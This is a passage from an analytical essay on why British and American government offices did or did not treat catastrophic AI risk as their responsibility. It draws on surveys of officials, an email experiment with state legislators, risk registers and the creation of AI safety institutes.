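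In July, Penny Mordaunt, then a minister at the Cabinet Office, introduced a consultation on national resilience. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes her as saying that the government needed to understand the work of Ord's institute in Oxford on humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. Her department planned for emergencies, and she spoke about AI in these terms two months before the departments for business and digital affairs did. The government's review of foreign and defence policy that year had also promised to build resilience to unlikely but catastrophic events.

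This sequence makes it likely that outside researchers influenced the strategy, and some of their supporters have credited *Future Proof* with the passage. The strategy's more specific promises resemble what the researchers wanted. Ministers promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and to assess the government's technical expertise. In 2022 Ord and Mercer, writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were still asking for better tracking of progress and more technical experts. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the promises came from the researchers, because drafters who had read Russell's book could have arrived at similar ones, and the pandemic had made people in Whitehall more willing to discuss disasters.

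On the day the strategy was published, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate the risks. They added that it now had to fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury settles departments' budgets.

Much of the promised work was further thinking. Ministers wrote that central government would work with the security services to consider AI, both narrow and more general, as "a top-level security issue". The Ministry of Defence was to explain how it would develop and use AI, and a research programme emphasising theory was to support safety. Within about three months, the government had published a transparency standard for public bodies' algorithms, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published its plan for a market in checking AI systems, both of which were on the same list of actions. No assessment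 of long-term AI risk had been published by the end of 2022. Ministers had also promised a White Paper on regulating AI for early 2022. It appeared in March 2023, according to the chronology in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024).

The two governments differed more in their opinions about superintelligence than in what they promised to do about it. American officials thought it should barely affect policy, and recommended research and monitoring. British ministers said they took it seriously, and promised research, monitoring and an assessment. If that stated belief had driven policy, the British list should have been much longer or come with a budget. This is some evidence for the location explanation, since two departments devoted to growth may have been willing to express worry but unable or unwilling to fund a larger response. It is also possible that few of the people who approved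 the strategy believed the statement. An opinion can appear in a government document because one official wanted it there and nobody else objected strongly enough to take it out.

The Treasury's files for the 2021 Spending Review would help to decide between these. If the Office for AI asked for money to assess long-term risks and the Treasury refused, then at least some officials meant what they had written, and the obstacle was the Treasury. If it never asked, the officials who wrote the sentence were probably less worried than it suggests, or they knew from experience that the Treasury would refuse.

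## What surveys and experiments show about policymakers' views

Only a few officials publish their reasoning or agree to long interviews, but researchers have also asked hundreds or thousands of American politicians identical questions or sent them randomly varied emails. If people's positions determined what they paid attention to, a differently worded message or a year of startling news should have had little effect.

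### Six emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting each legislator to an online seminar that December. The experiment, published as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023), randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. The emails either told a story about AI, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, for comparison, only described the think tank. Each of these three types had one version about economic and international competition and another about social and ethical effects. The competition story was about the contest between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty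 match by facial-recognition software.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. They counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar or attended it. In their summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they report that a story raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the plain description of the think tank. Expert information raised it by about as much. This increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain description (an invented figure), 13 would have responded to a story.

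Legislators of both parties engaged as much with emails about the ethics of AI as with emails about its economics. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers talked about AI mainly as a matter of innovation. In a separate study of federal documents, Daniel Schiff found that innovation was the leading frame far more often than ethics. Federal agencies may have written about growth because it was part of their job, while legislators, who had no such duty, may have been open to either subject. But the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare, because clicking on a link takes much less effort than writing a strategy.

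The experiment is evidence against any claim that position alone determines attention, since people with the same job responded differently to different emails. But it is a weak test of the location explanation, because state legislators can introduce bills on almost anything. An industry official might also have clicked on the story about Robert Williams and then returned to attracting investment. The researchers measured interest on only one occasion, and sometimes perhaps an aide's interest rather than the legislator's. They did not measure whether anyone later proposed a law.

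Working conditions did seem to matter. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than those that meet for only a month or so a year. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to respond. These conditions were not randomly assigned, so something else about the states may explain why some legislators engaged more.

None of the emails was about catastrophic AI risk. Advocates could not have told a true story about a victim of humans losing control of AI, because there had been none. But if facts attract as much interest as stories, the lack of a victim may have hurt advocates' chances of getting a legislator's attention less than Kingdon's emphasis on focusing events suggests. It could still have severely hurt their chances of getting a law passed.

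### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials from US counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In April and May 2022, 524 officials responded, and 504 did so when the researchers repeated the survey in May and June 2023. The first round happened to take place about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the second about six months after.

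| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points in a year, although the jobs of county commissioners and town councillors had hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that policymakers' opinions about AI can change substantially while their remits stay the same. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, but the survey cannot separate its effect from that of other events that year. The researchers also drew a new sample each time, so the survey does not show whether individuals changed their minds.

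It is less clear whether officials' expectations changed along with their support for regulation. The survey asked about 17 effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, on matters such as jobs, surveillance and democracy. The main analysis, which treated "I don't know" as a neutral answer, found no statistically significant change in any of them. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what the officials who answered "I don't know" would have said, five changes became significant, with officials expecting worse effects on jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. These results and the much gloomier answers about 2100 suggest that opinions of AI itself did worsen, though not evenly.

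With both years combined, 57 per cent of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make them. Officials who expect another part of government to regulate AI can easily say that "the government" should do it.

The survey of these officials included no questions about human extinction, loss of control or AI-assisted terrorism, although the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks, paid for it. The closest question was whether AI would make war between great powers more likely. Some 56 per cent thought it would, and 24 per cent did not know. Such a war could be catastrophic, but an official could think AI makes it more likely without worrying about terrorism or loss of control. In answer to another question, 72 per cent favoured regulation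 to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", a phrase broad enough to cover both reliable brakes and unbiased hiring.

The survey also included a small experiment in which a random group of officials read a prompt before answering the question about AI's effect up to 2100. The prompt asked them to think of children born in their community that day, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. It made no significant difference to their answers. Reminding policymakers of the distant future may therefore do little to change how dangerous they think AI is. It could still affect how much they care about the danger, which the experiment did not measure.

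An earlier survey was even less related to the subject. In October 2020, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials whether they approved of uses of AI such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery (*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, 2021).

### Choosing the subject a bill belongs to

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a study of four AI laws with a survey of the same state legislators, which followed the Schiffs' email experiment. In late 2021 and early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded, about 2 per cent of those invited. People who answer a survey on AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

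Most of these legislators were worried about AI before ChatGPT existed. When asked, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. Given a choice of two statements, 73 per cent chose the one in which AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one in which they would be fairly easy to address. The parties disagreed more about remedies. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to think that the risks of AI-controlled weapons outweighed the benefits, by 65 per cent to 29 per cent. The weapons question mentioned a "reckless arms race", which was the closest the survey came to asking about catastrophe.

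Jacobson and colleagues studied the votes, testimony and debates on four laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, and concluded that sponsors engaged in "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the group of people, institutions and accepted ideas around one subject, such as insurance or policing. AI touches many subjects, so sponsors can often choose which one a bill seems to belong to by how they describe the problem, what remedy they propose and which witnesses they invite. Members of Congress do something similar when they write a bill to suit a friendly committee, but sponsors who shop for a subsystem choose the subject of the debate as well as the body that holds it.

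Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator in Idaho, proposed a bill on computer programs that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. It originally required proof that the programs were free of racial bias. Opponents doubted that the bias existed, and a defence lawyers' representative thought the existing bail system was less fair than the programs. Chaney and his allies then dropped the requirement and argued for openness about how the programs worked. They also presented the bill as part of a wider question about government use of technology. A witness from a civil liberties group interested some of the doubters by describing a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in health-care decisions. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

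Two AI bills in Colorado divided legislators differently. In 2021 they debated AI in insurance as a dispute between business and civil rights groups. Fourteen witnesses from insurance and commerce opposed the bill or wanted major exceptions, twelve campaign groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition covered both schools and the police. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

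If sponsors can choose the subject a bill belongs to, its location depends partly on political strategy. People worried about catastrophic AI risk could have presented it as an emergency-planning issue, as Portman and Peters did with their 2022 bill on catastrophic risks in general. The location explanation is incomplete without a reason why so few tried. One reason may be a shortage of allies. In Idaho, a trade body for bail insurers helped write the bill because the programs threatened its members' business. No established industry stood to lose business in the same way from AI that people might one day be unable to control.

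The evidence for subsystem shopping is suggestive but not strong. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses and remedies as well as their subjects, so something other than the addition of schools may have won over Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that became law, which excludes sponsors who shopped for a better subject and failed.

State legislators seem to have kept to ordinary subjects even after talk of extinction became common. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who had studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, thought politicians were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" because the large companies leading the discussion saw it as a chance to make money. This was an informed impression rather than a finding of the study, since Parinandi and colleagues had sorted the bills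 only by whether they protected consumers, and a bill about catastrophe would not have stood out.

### What AI researchers would have told an official

Legislators in both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to about AI's social and ethical effects. The belief explanation depends partly on what academic experts thought, and several surveys asked them.

Katja Grace and colleagues sent their 2016 survey to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those invited. Their combined forecasts implied a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10 per cent chance within nine. The answers depended heavily on wording. When the question was about automating every occupation rather than every task, the 50 per cent date was more than 120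 years away. The median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and a 5 per cent chance that it would be extremely bad.

The American officials who wrote in October 2016 that general AI was at least decades away were therefore close to the middle of expert opinion on timing, although Grace's team did not publish its survey until the following year. The survey gives less support for setting the danger aside, because the researchers' answers fit a belief that the danger was far off but not that it was unreal.

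In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, a similar survey received 738 replies. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, but the researchers disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at zero, and 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. An official who questioned three of them at random would have had about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one who put it at 10 per cent or more. But an official who relied on a few industry contacts could easily have heard from three people who all thought the danger absurd.

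An official also had reason to distrust the exact figures. In the 2022 survey, one group of researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group, asked only about cases in which this happened because people failed to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording affected the answers or the groups happened to differ. Researchers who are good at building AI may also be poor at forecasting its effects on society, and those most interested in the question may have been more likely to reply.

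In a larger survey in 2023, the 2,778 respondents estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, about 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In their review of such work, Hatz and colleagues note that AI researchers are also highly concerned about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. Officials who wanted to work on nearer problems could therefore have found plenty of support among the same experts.

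### The civil servants missing from the surveys

None of these studies covers the national civil servants who were first responsible for AI policy. The state legislators and town councillors in them are all American elected officials who deal with many subjects. Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply even to state and federal policymakers in the United States. Nathan and Hyams interviewed some national and international officials, but 16 people are too few for a comparison between ministries.

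Researchers could test the location explanation directly by surveying officials of similar rank in industry, digital, defence, health and emergency-planning ministries, preferably in several countries. They would ask the officials how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, when it might happen and whether a government could do anything about it, and then what they would do at work. For example, each official might read the same short warning about loss of control and decide whether to propose a plan to a superior, pass the warning to another ministry or file it. To separate the effect of a ministry's formal responsibility from that of its habits, the researchers could tell a random half of the officials that their own ministry was responsible for the risk.

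Both kinds of question are necessary. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25 per cent of emergency planners would propose a plan but only 13 per cent of industry officials would. That gap could arise in two different ways.

| | Emergency planners | Industry officials, if location matters | Industry officials, if belief matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who think the danger serious | 30% | 30% | 6% |
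| Share of these who would propose a plan | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of the others who would propose a plan | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total who would propose a plan | 25% | 13% | 13% |

In the middle column, industry officials are as worried as emergency planners but much less willing to act. In the last column, worried officials behave alike in both ministries, but the industry ministry has fewer of them. Researchers who asked officials only about their plans could not distinguish between these two cases.

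Even the last column would not explain why the industry ministry had so few worried officials, so researchers would also need to follow people as they moved between ministries. A graduate scheme in Britain's civil service rotates trainees through departments, and researchers could question them before and after each move. If trainees became less worried about AI after a year in a business department, and more worried after a year in emergency planning, the departments would probably be shaping their beliefs.

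Such a survey would be hard to carry out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as 25 versus 13 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need replies from about 170 officials in each kind of ministry. If only 2 per cent replied, as in the survey of state legislators, they would have to approach about 8,500 in each, far more than work on AI or emergency planning in most governments. They would therefore need ministers' permission and active help. A survey taken now also could not reliably show what officials thought in 2018.

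## What happened when responsibility and opinion changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister. Within a year, his government had a £100 million institute to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control. Ministers had also reorganised the departments responsible for AI, and leading researchers and company heads had publicly warned that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Responsibility and opinion both changed, but at different times, and the order gives some evidence about which mattered more.

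### From a growth department to a safety institute

| Date in 2023 | Event | Treatment of catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Absent from its mission and priorities |
| 29 March | The department publishes a white paper on regulating AI | One of the risks that a new central team would monitor |
| 24 April | Ministers announce a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce | Minor; the aims are mainly national capability and wider use |
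| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | They discuss "existential threats" |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety | The summit's main subject is the most advanced AI |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes head of the taskforce | The taskforce turns towards safety |
| 3 August | The Cabinet Office publishes a new National Risk Register | AI is a "chronic risk", with no score |
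| Autumn | The science department sets up a Central AI Risk Function | The team starts a separate register of AI risks |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Loss of control is on the agenda of both |

Sunak built the new department from parts of the business and digital departments, which had shared AI policy until then. *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), the UK government paper that set out the change, listed a "pro-innovation approach" to AI regulation under the fifth of six priorities. The same plan moved the team that screens foreign investments for threats to national security from the business department to the Cabinet Office. Sunak was therefore willing to move a security subject out of a department concerned with growth, but he did not do so with AI.

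The white paper that followed in March kept earlier governments' policy of leaving particular uses of AI to existing regulators. Ministers thought it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. But the UK government also promised a central team to watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Officials explained that many AI risks did not fit any single regulator's remit and might go unaddressed. This was the problem Downs called no-man's-land, and the officials describing it worked in a department whose main job was growth. As in the 2021 strategy, they recognised the problem but had not yet given anyone money to deal with it.

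*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how quickly the taskforce changed. In April its purpose was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and help Britain become a science and technology superpower by 2030. A month later, the UK government wrote in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) that the taskforce would also "advance approaches to AI safety". Hogarth, its new head, was a technology investor who had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had also written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race".

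### What the order of events suggests

This sequence counts against a strict version of the location explanation. The February reorganisation left AI in a department devoted to growth, and the white paper seven weeks later was largely what one would expect from such a department. The turn towards safety came in May and June, although the department's formal responsibilities had not changed. Its growth remit evidently did not prevent spending on catastrophic risk once the prime minister wanted it.

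However, seven weeks is little time to judge a reorganisation. The white paper was also about a year late, so much of its thinking probably predated both the department and ChatGPT. We do not know what the department would have done by 2024 if Sunak had shown no interest.

Krasner's argument that presidents can overrule their bureaucracies whenever they pay attention fits the British case well. But Sunak gave the job to a new taskforce rather than simply assigning it to the department's existing AI policy officials. The taskforce's head reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, an arrangement copied from the group that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The taskforce could hire people from AI companies and test models, which the policy officials could not easily have done. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a journalist that he would once have expected a government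 testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as fast as a start-up. Sunak would have had less need for a new body if the existing offices had been well suited to the work. The case is therefore consistent with a modest version of the location explanation, in which remits obstruct action but a determined leader can get round them.

The belief explanation also needs refining, because it is not obvious which belief changed. Few of those involved seem to have concluded that disaster was close. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, delegates at Bletchley Park described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and thought they posed no existential risk. Shortly before the summit, Sunak told the public that there was no cause for alarm yet. American officials had set superintelligence aside in 2016 because it seemed remote. British ministers were not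 much more alarmed by existing systems in 2023 but created an institute anyway. The belief that changed may have been less about when the danger would arrive than about whether a government could usefully prepare for it.

The economic frame did not disappear either. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, covered many dangers but called the "overarching risk" a loss of trust that would deny people the technology's benefits. The paper said it was not government policy. People worried about catastrophe now benefited from much the same argument about trust that had earlier helped rights advocates.

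A prime minister's words alone had achieved little before. In September 2019, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No programme followed. Johnson may not have meant it very seriously, but he also had much less to adopt in 2019 than Sunak did four years later.

### Why Britain got tests and a summit

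Kingdon's multiple streams framework can help explain what the government chose to do. The focusing event was ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Like AlphaGo's victory in 2016, it was a demonstration rather than a disaster, and officials could see it as a reason to catch up or to worry. Britain's first large response, the April taskforce, was mainly an attempt to catch up, much as South Korea's had been after AlphaGo.

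Experts did much to establish the other interpretation. Thousands of people signed the March open letter, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, signed it, as did the three company heads who had met Sunak six days earlier. The statement therefore can't have prompted the meeting, although its signatories had presumably been saying similar things in private. After the statement, a minister could no longer dismiss the danger as a belief held only by people outside the field.

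The proposals were already largely ready. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark had proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had suggested that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues report that the company heads argued for a summit on AI governance when they met Sunak. As in the garbage can model, a solution had existed for years before anyone attached it to this problem.

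Both measures also met Kingdon's criteria of feasibility, cost and acceptability. Testing required no new law, the companies were willing to cooperate, and £100 million was already available. The pause that Hogarth had supported would have failed on acceptability at least, as did binding rules on developers for the time being. Sunak said at the Royal Society in October that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

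This account is weakest on politics, because no powerful group of voters was asking for any of it. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill also thought Sunak should be taken at his word, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Sunak had good connections in Silicon Valley, and Britain was looking for an international role outside the European Union. The political stream may have been favourable mainly because Sunak was in office.

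Hogarth is the clearest example of a policy entrepreneur inside the government. Another was Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak chose to prepare the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black. Neither was solely responsible for Sunak's change of direction, because Sunak met the company heads before he appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce, and he gave Clifford the summit role later still. The company heads were also policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they had a commercial reason to prefer voluntary tests to legislation. CSIS recorded complaints from civil rights groups and trade unions that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. Most of the civil-society organisations in London the week of the summit met separately at the British Library, because the government had not invited them to Bletchley Park.

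Governments elsewhere responded to the same events with whatever they already had under way. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems in June 2023. Negotiators later added stricter rules for models that could pose "systemic risk", at first defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden, who had no such bill before him, signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of AI systems more advanced than any then existing to report their training and safety tests to the government. ChatGPT and the expert warnings help explain why all three governments acted in 2023, but existing institutions and pending decisions better explain why one passed a law while another set up a laboratory.

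As multiple streams theory predicted, governments acted within months, and their first measures were ones specialists had already developed. The theory also predicted that they would do so even if the scientific evidence had changed little. The events of 2023 could not test that prediction, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model, in March. Ministers responding only to new evidence might have acted at the same speed.

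### AI in the risk registers

While the science department was building its taskforce, officials in the Cabinet Office were finishing the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). They described 89 risks of sudden emergencies and scored most of them for likelihood and impact. AI was not among the 89 because officials had decided to treat long-term, "chronic" risks separately. They discussed it in a few paragraphs, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. They wrote that AI could, for example, spread more misinformation or, if handled badly, "reduce economic competitiveness". The register was published ten weeks after the prime minister had discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies.

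The simple version of the location explanation does not easily account for this contrast. In the same months and under the same prime minister, the growth department acquired a well-funded safety team, while the office responsible for emergencies did not even score the risk. Procedure explains part of the difference, because officials had completed the classified assessment behind the register in autumn 2022, probably before ChatGPT's release and certainly before the warnings of the following spring. They had extended the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, but loss of control still didn't look like an emergency that might happen within that time.

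Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported that AI was one of the chronic risks the government had removed. But officials had not scored AI in the 2020 register either, so there was no real entry to remove. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, objected in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that AI could also cause sudden harm, for example by making accidents or cyberattacks worse. It asked the government to name the department or team that owned each risk.

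The officials who wrote the register referred readers to the science department's taskforce, summit and white paper instead of giving AI a score. Once another department was clearly responsible for AI, emergency planners had an easy reason to leave the subject to it.

The science department soon had a register of its own. According to a minister's answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, the department set up its Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for risks from AI. Early in 2024 the department told an MP, in another answer reproduced on the site, that it would begin publishing the register that spring. By December, after a change of government, ministers would say only that they were considering how to involve the public. That answer came from Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific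 adviser who had criticised the two-year outlook.

The Cabinet Office eventually produced the separate assessment of long-term dangers it had promised. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, produced with the Government Office for Science and published in July 2025, examined 26 risks. Its entry on AI covered biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with designing biological weapons. The entry therefore included catastrophic misuse but did not name loss of control. The national register's short timescale cannot explain this omission, because that timescale did not apply to this analysis.

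In February 2026, an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not promise that it would. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the 2025 national register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own register included loss of control. The department that promotes AI was now responsible for this danger, after years in which nobody clearly had been. But it had not published its register, so outsiders could not tell how likely officials thought a loss of control was or what they planned to do about one.

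Emergency planners kept adding technological dangers that they could describe as single events to the UK's National Risk Register. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, they added cyberattacks on water systems and the police to the July 2026 edition, along with a mass computer failure like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024.

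### Whether British attention lasted

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, but the institute survived under a Labour government that had less reason to protect a Conservative prime minister's project. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, as a minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). It was also running a programme to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI systems controllable. The new attention to AI safety therefore did not depend entirely on Sunak. An office with staff and a budget can continue its work after the politician who wanted it has gone, and the institute's survival is some of the better evidence that having an owner matters. However, AI also kept improving, which gave Labour ministers their own reasons to keep the institute.

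In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained in the 2026 debate that this muddled two distinct concepts. The new name put more weight on deliberate misuse, but the programme on controllable AI shows that ministers had not abandoned work on loss of control. The change was a bigger setback for people who had wanted the institute to work on digital rights.

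Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but had not introduced such a bill by January 2026. That month, Leong said he thought a single bill covering all of AI would be very difficult.

Peter Kyle's change of position illustrates Miles's law. In November 2023, as Labour's spokesman on technology, he called Sunak an "inaction man" for declining to regulate after warning of dangers to national security. By July 2024 Kyle was in charge of the science department, and he now pointed out that some technology companies spent more on innovation than the entire British state. He argued that ministers should approach them with humility and "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing American investment may have held back the bill. One would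 expect that pressure in a department responsible for attracting investment. But opposition politicians often demand more than they later deliver, whatever department they go on to run.

Clement-Jones is a counterexample. He chaired the Lords committee that wrote in 2018 that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. In the 2026 debate, he urged the government to pass binding legislation before such machines existed. He sat in the House of Lords throughout, so a new post cannot explain the difference between the committee's judgement and his later speech. New evidence or expert warnings are much more likely explanations.

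The warnings had also spread to the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, whose comment about future AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control" gave the debate its subject. Leong replied that advanced AI now mattered to national security, and that the warning was about responsibility, not science fiction. In the same speech he described a Sovereign AI Unit with about £500 million to support British AI companies, more than thirty times the amount for research on controllable AI. The comparison leaves out the rest of the institute's budget, but the government was still spending much more confidently on growth.

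### Washington changes course twice

The United States created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, alongside Britain's. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. The agency was well suited to designing tests, but it had no power to stop a company from releasing a model, and its parent department existed to help American business.

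President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Lutnick also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and assess rival countries' AI. The center kept some work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

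This change came after the institute got new political leaders, and the government's view of what it was for changed with them. The institute had stayed in the same agency and department, so its location cannot explain the change. But being in a commerce department may have made the institute, which tests AI, easier to redirect towards commerce.

Trump's administration then moved some way back towards oversight. On 29 September 2026, companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed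 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and how much the accord does about catastrophic risk will depend heavily on what those standards require.

Trump was president in both 2025 and 2026, so a change of leader cannot explain the second turn. AI had become much more capable by then, and he or his advisers may have changed their minds about what it required. The administration had also given the work to a task force that was closer to the president than the centre in the Commerce Department was, so organisation changed here as well.

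### Too many changes at once

In Britain, four things changed between November 2022 and November 2023: what AI could do, what experts said about it in public, what the prime minister cared about, and which offices dealt with it. Treating each change as either present or absent gives sixteen possible combinations. Britain had roughly none of the changes at the start and all of them at the end. It had a third combination in the weeks around the March white paper, when AI had improved and the new department existed but Sunak had not yet taken up safety. The government did little about catastrophic risk during that period, but it lasted only a few weeks.

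The four changes probably also caused one another. Better AI alarmed researchers, their warnings and the company heads' visit influenced Sunak, and Sunak created the taskforce. If that is right, most of the new organisation in 2023 resulted from changed opinion at the top. The survey of American local officials found that their opinions were shifting too, even though their jobs had not changed.

A prime minister can push a subject through a department whose incentives and tools are badly suited to it. Sunak's intervention shows that departmental remits could not withstand a leader's sustained attention, but they may still have helped keep the subject from reaching earlier leaders. British events after 2022 cannot settle whether they did, because by then newspapers were widely reporting the warnings.

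## Whether other catastrophic risks fared better with an owner

If governments neglected catastrophic AI risk because no office owned it, we would expect them to have prepared better for dangers that an office did own. Britain's health department was responsible for pandemic planning, and NASA for finding asteroids that might hit the Earth. By contrast, when the American government began heavily promoting nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) around 2000, some people warned of a disaster that no agency had the job of preventing.

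### Britain's plan for influenza

Under the lead-department system, the health department owned the risk of a pandemic, and officials took that risk seriously. *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, found that since 2005 they had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk (Hallett, 2024). When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a senior official wrote in his briefing papers that the chance of a flu pandemic in any year was 3 per cent, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people.

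By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in Britain had died with COVID-19. In Hallett's words, the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for flu, and the government more or less abandoned it as soon as the new virus arrived.

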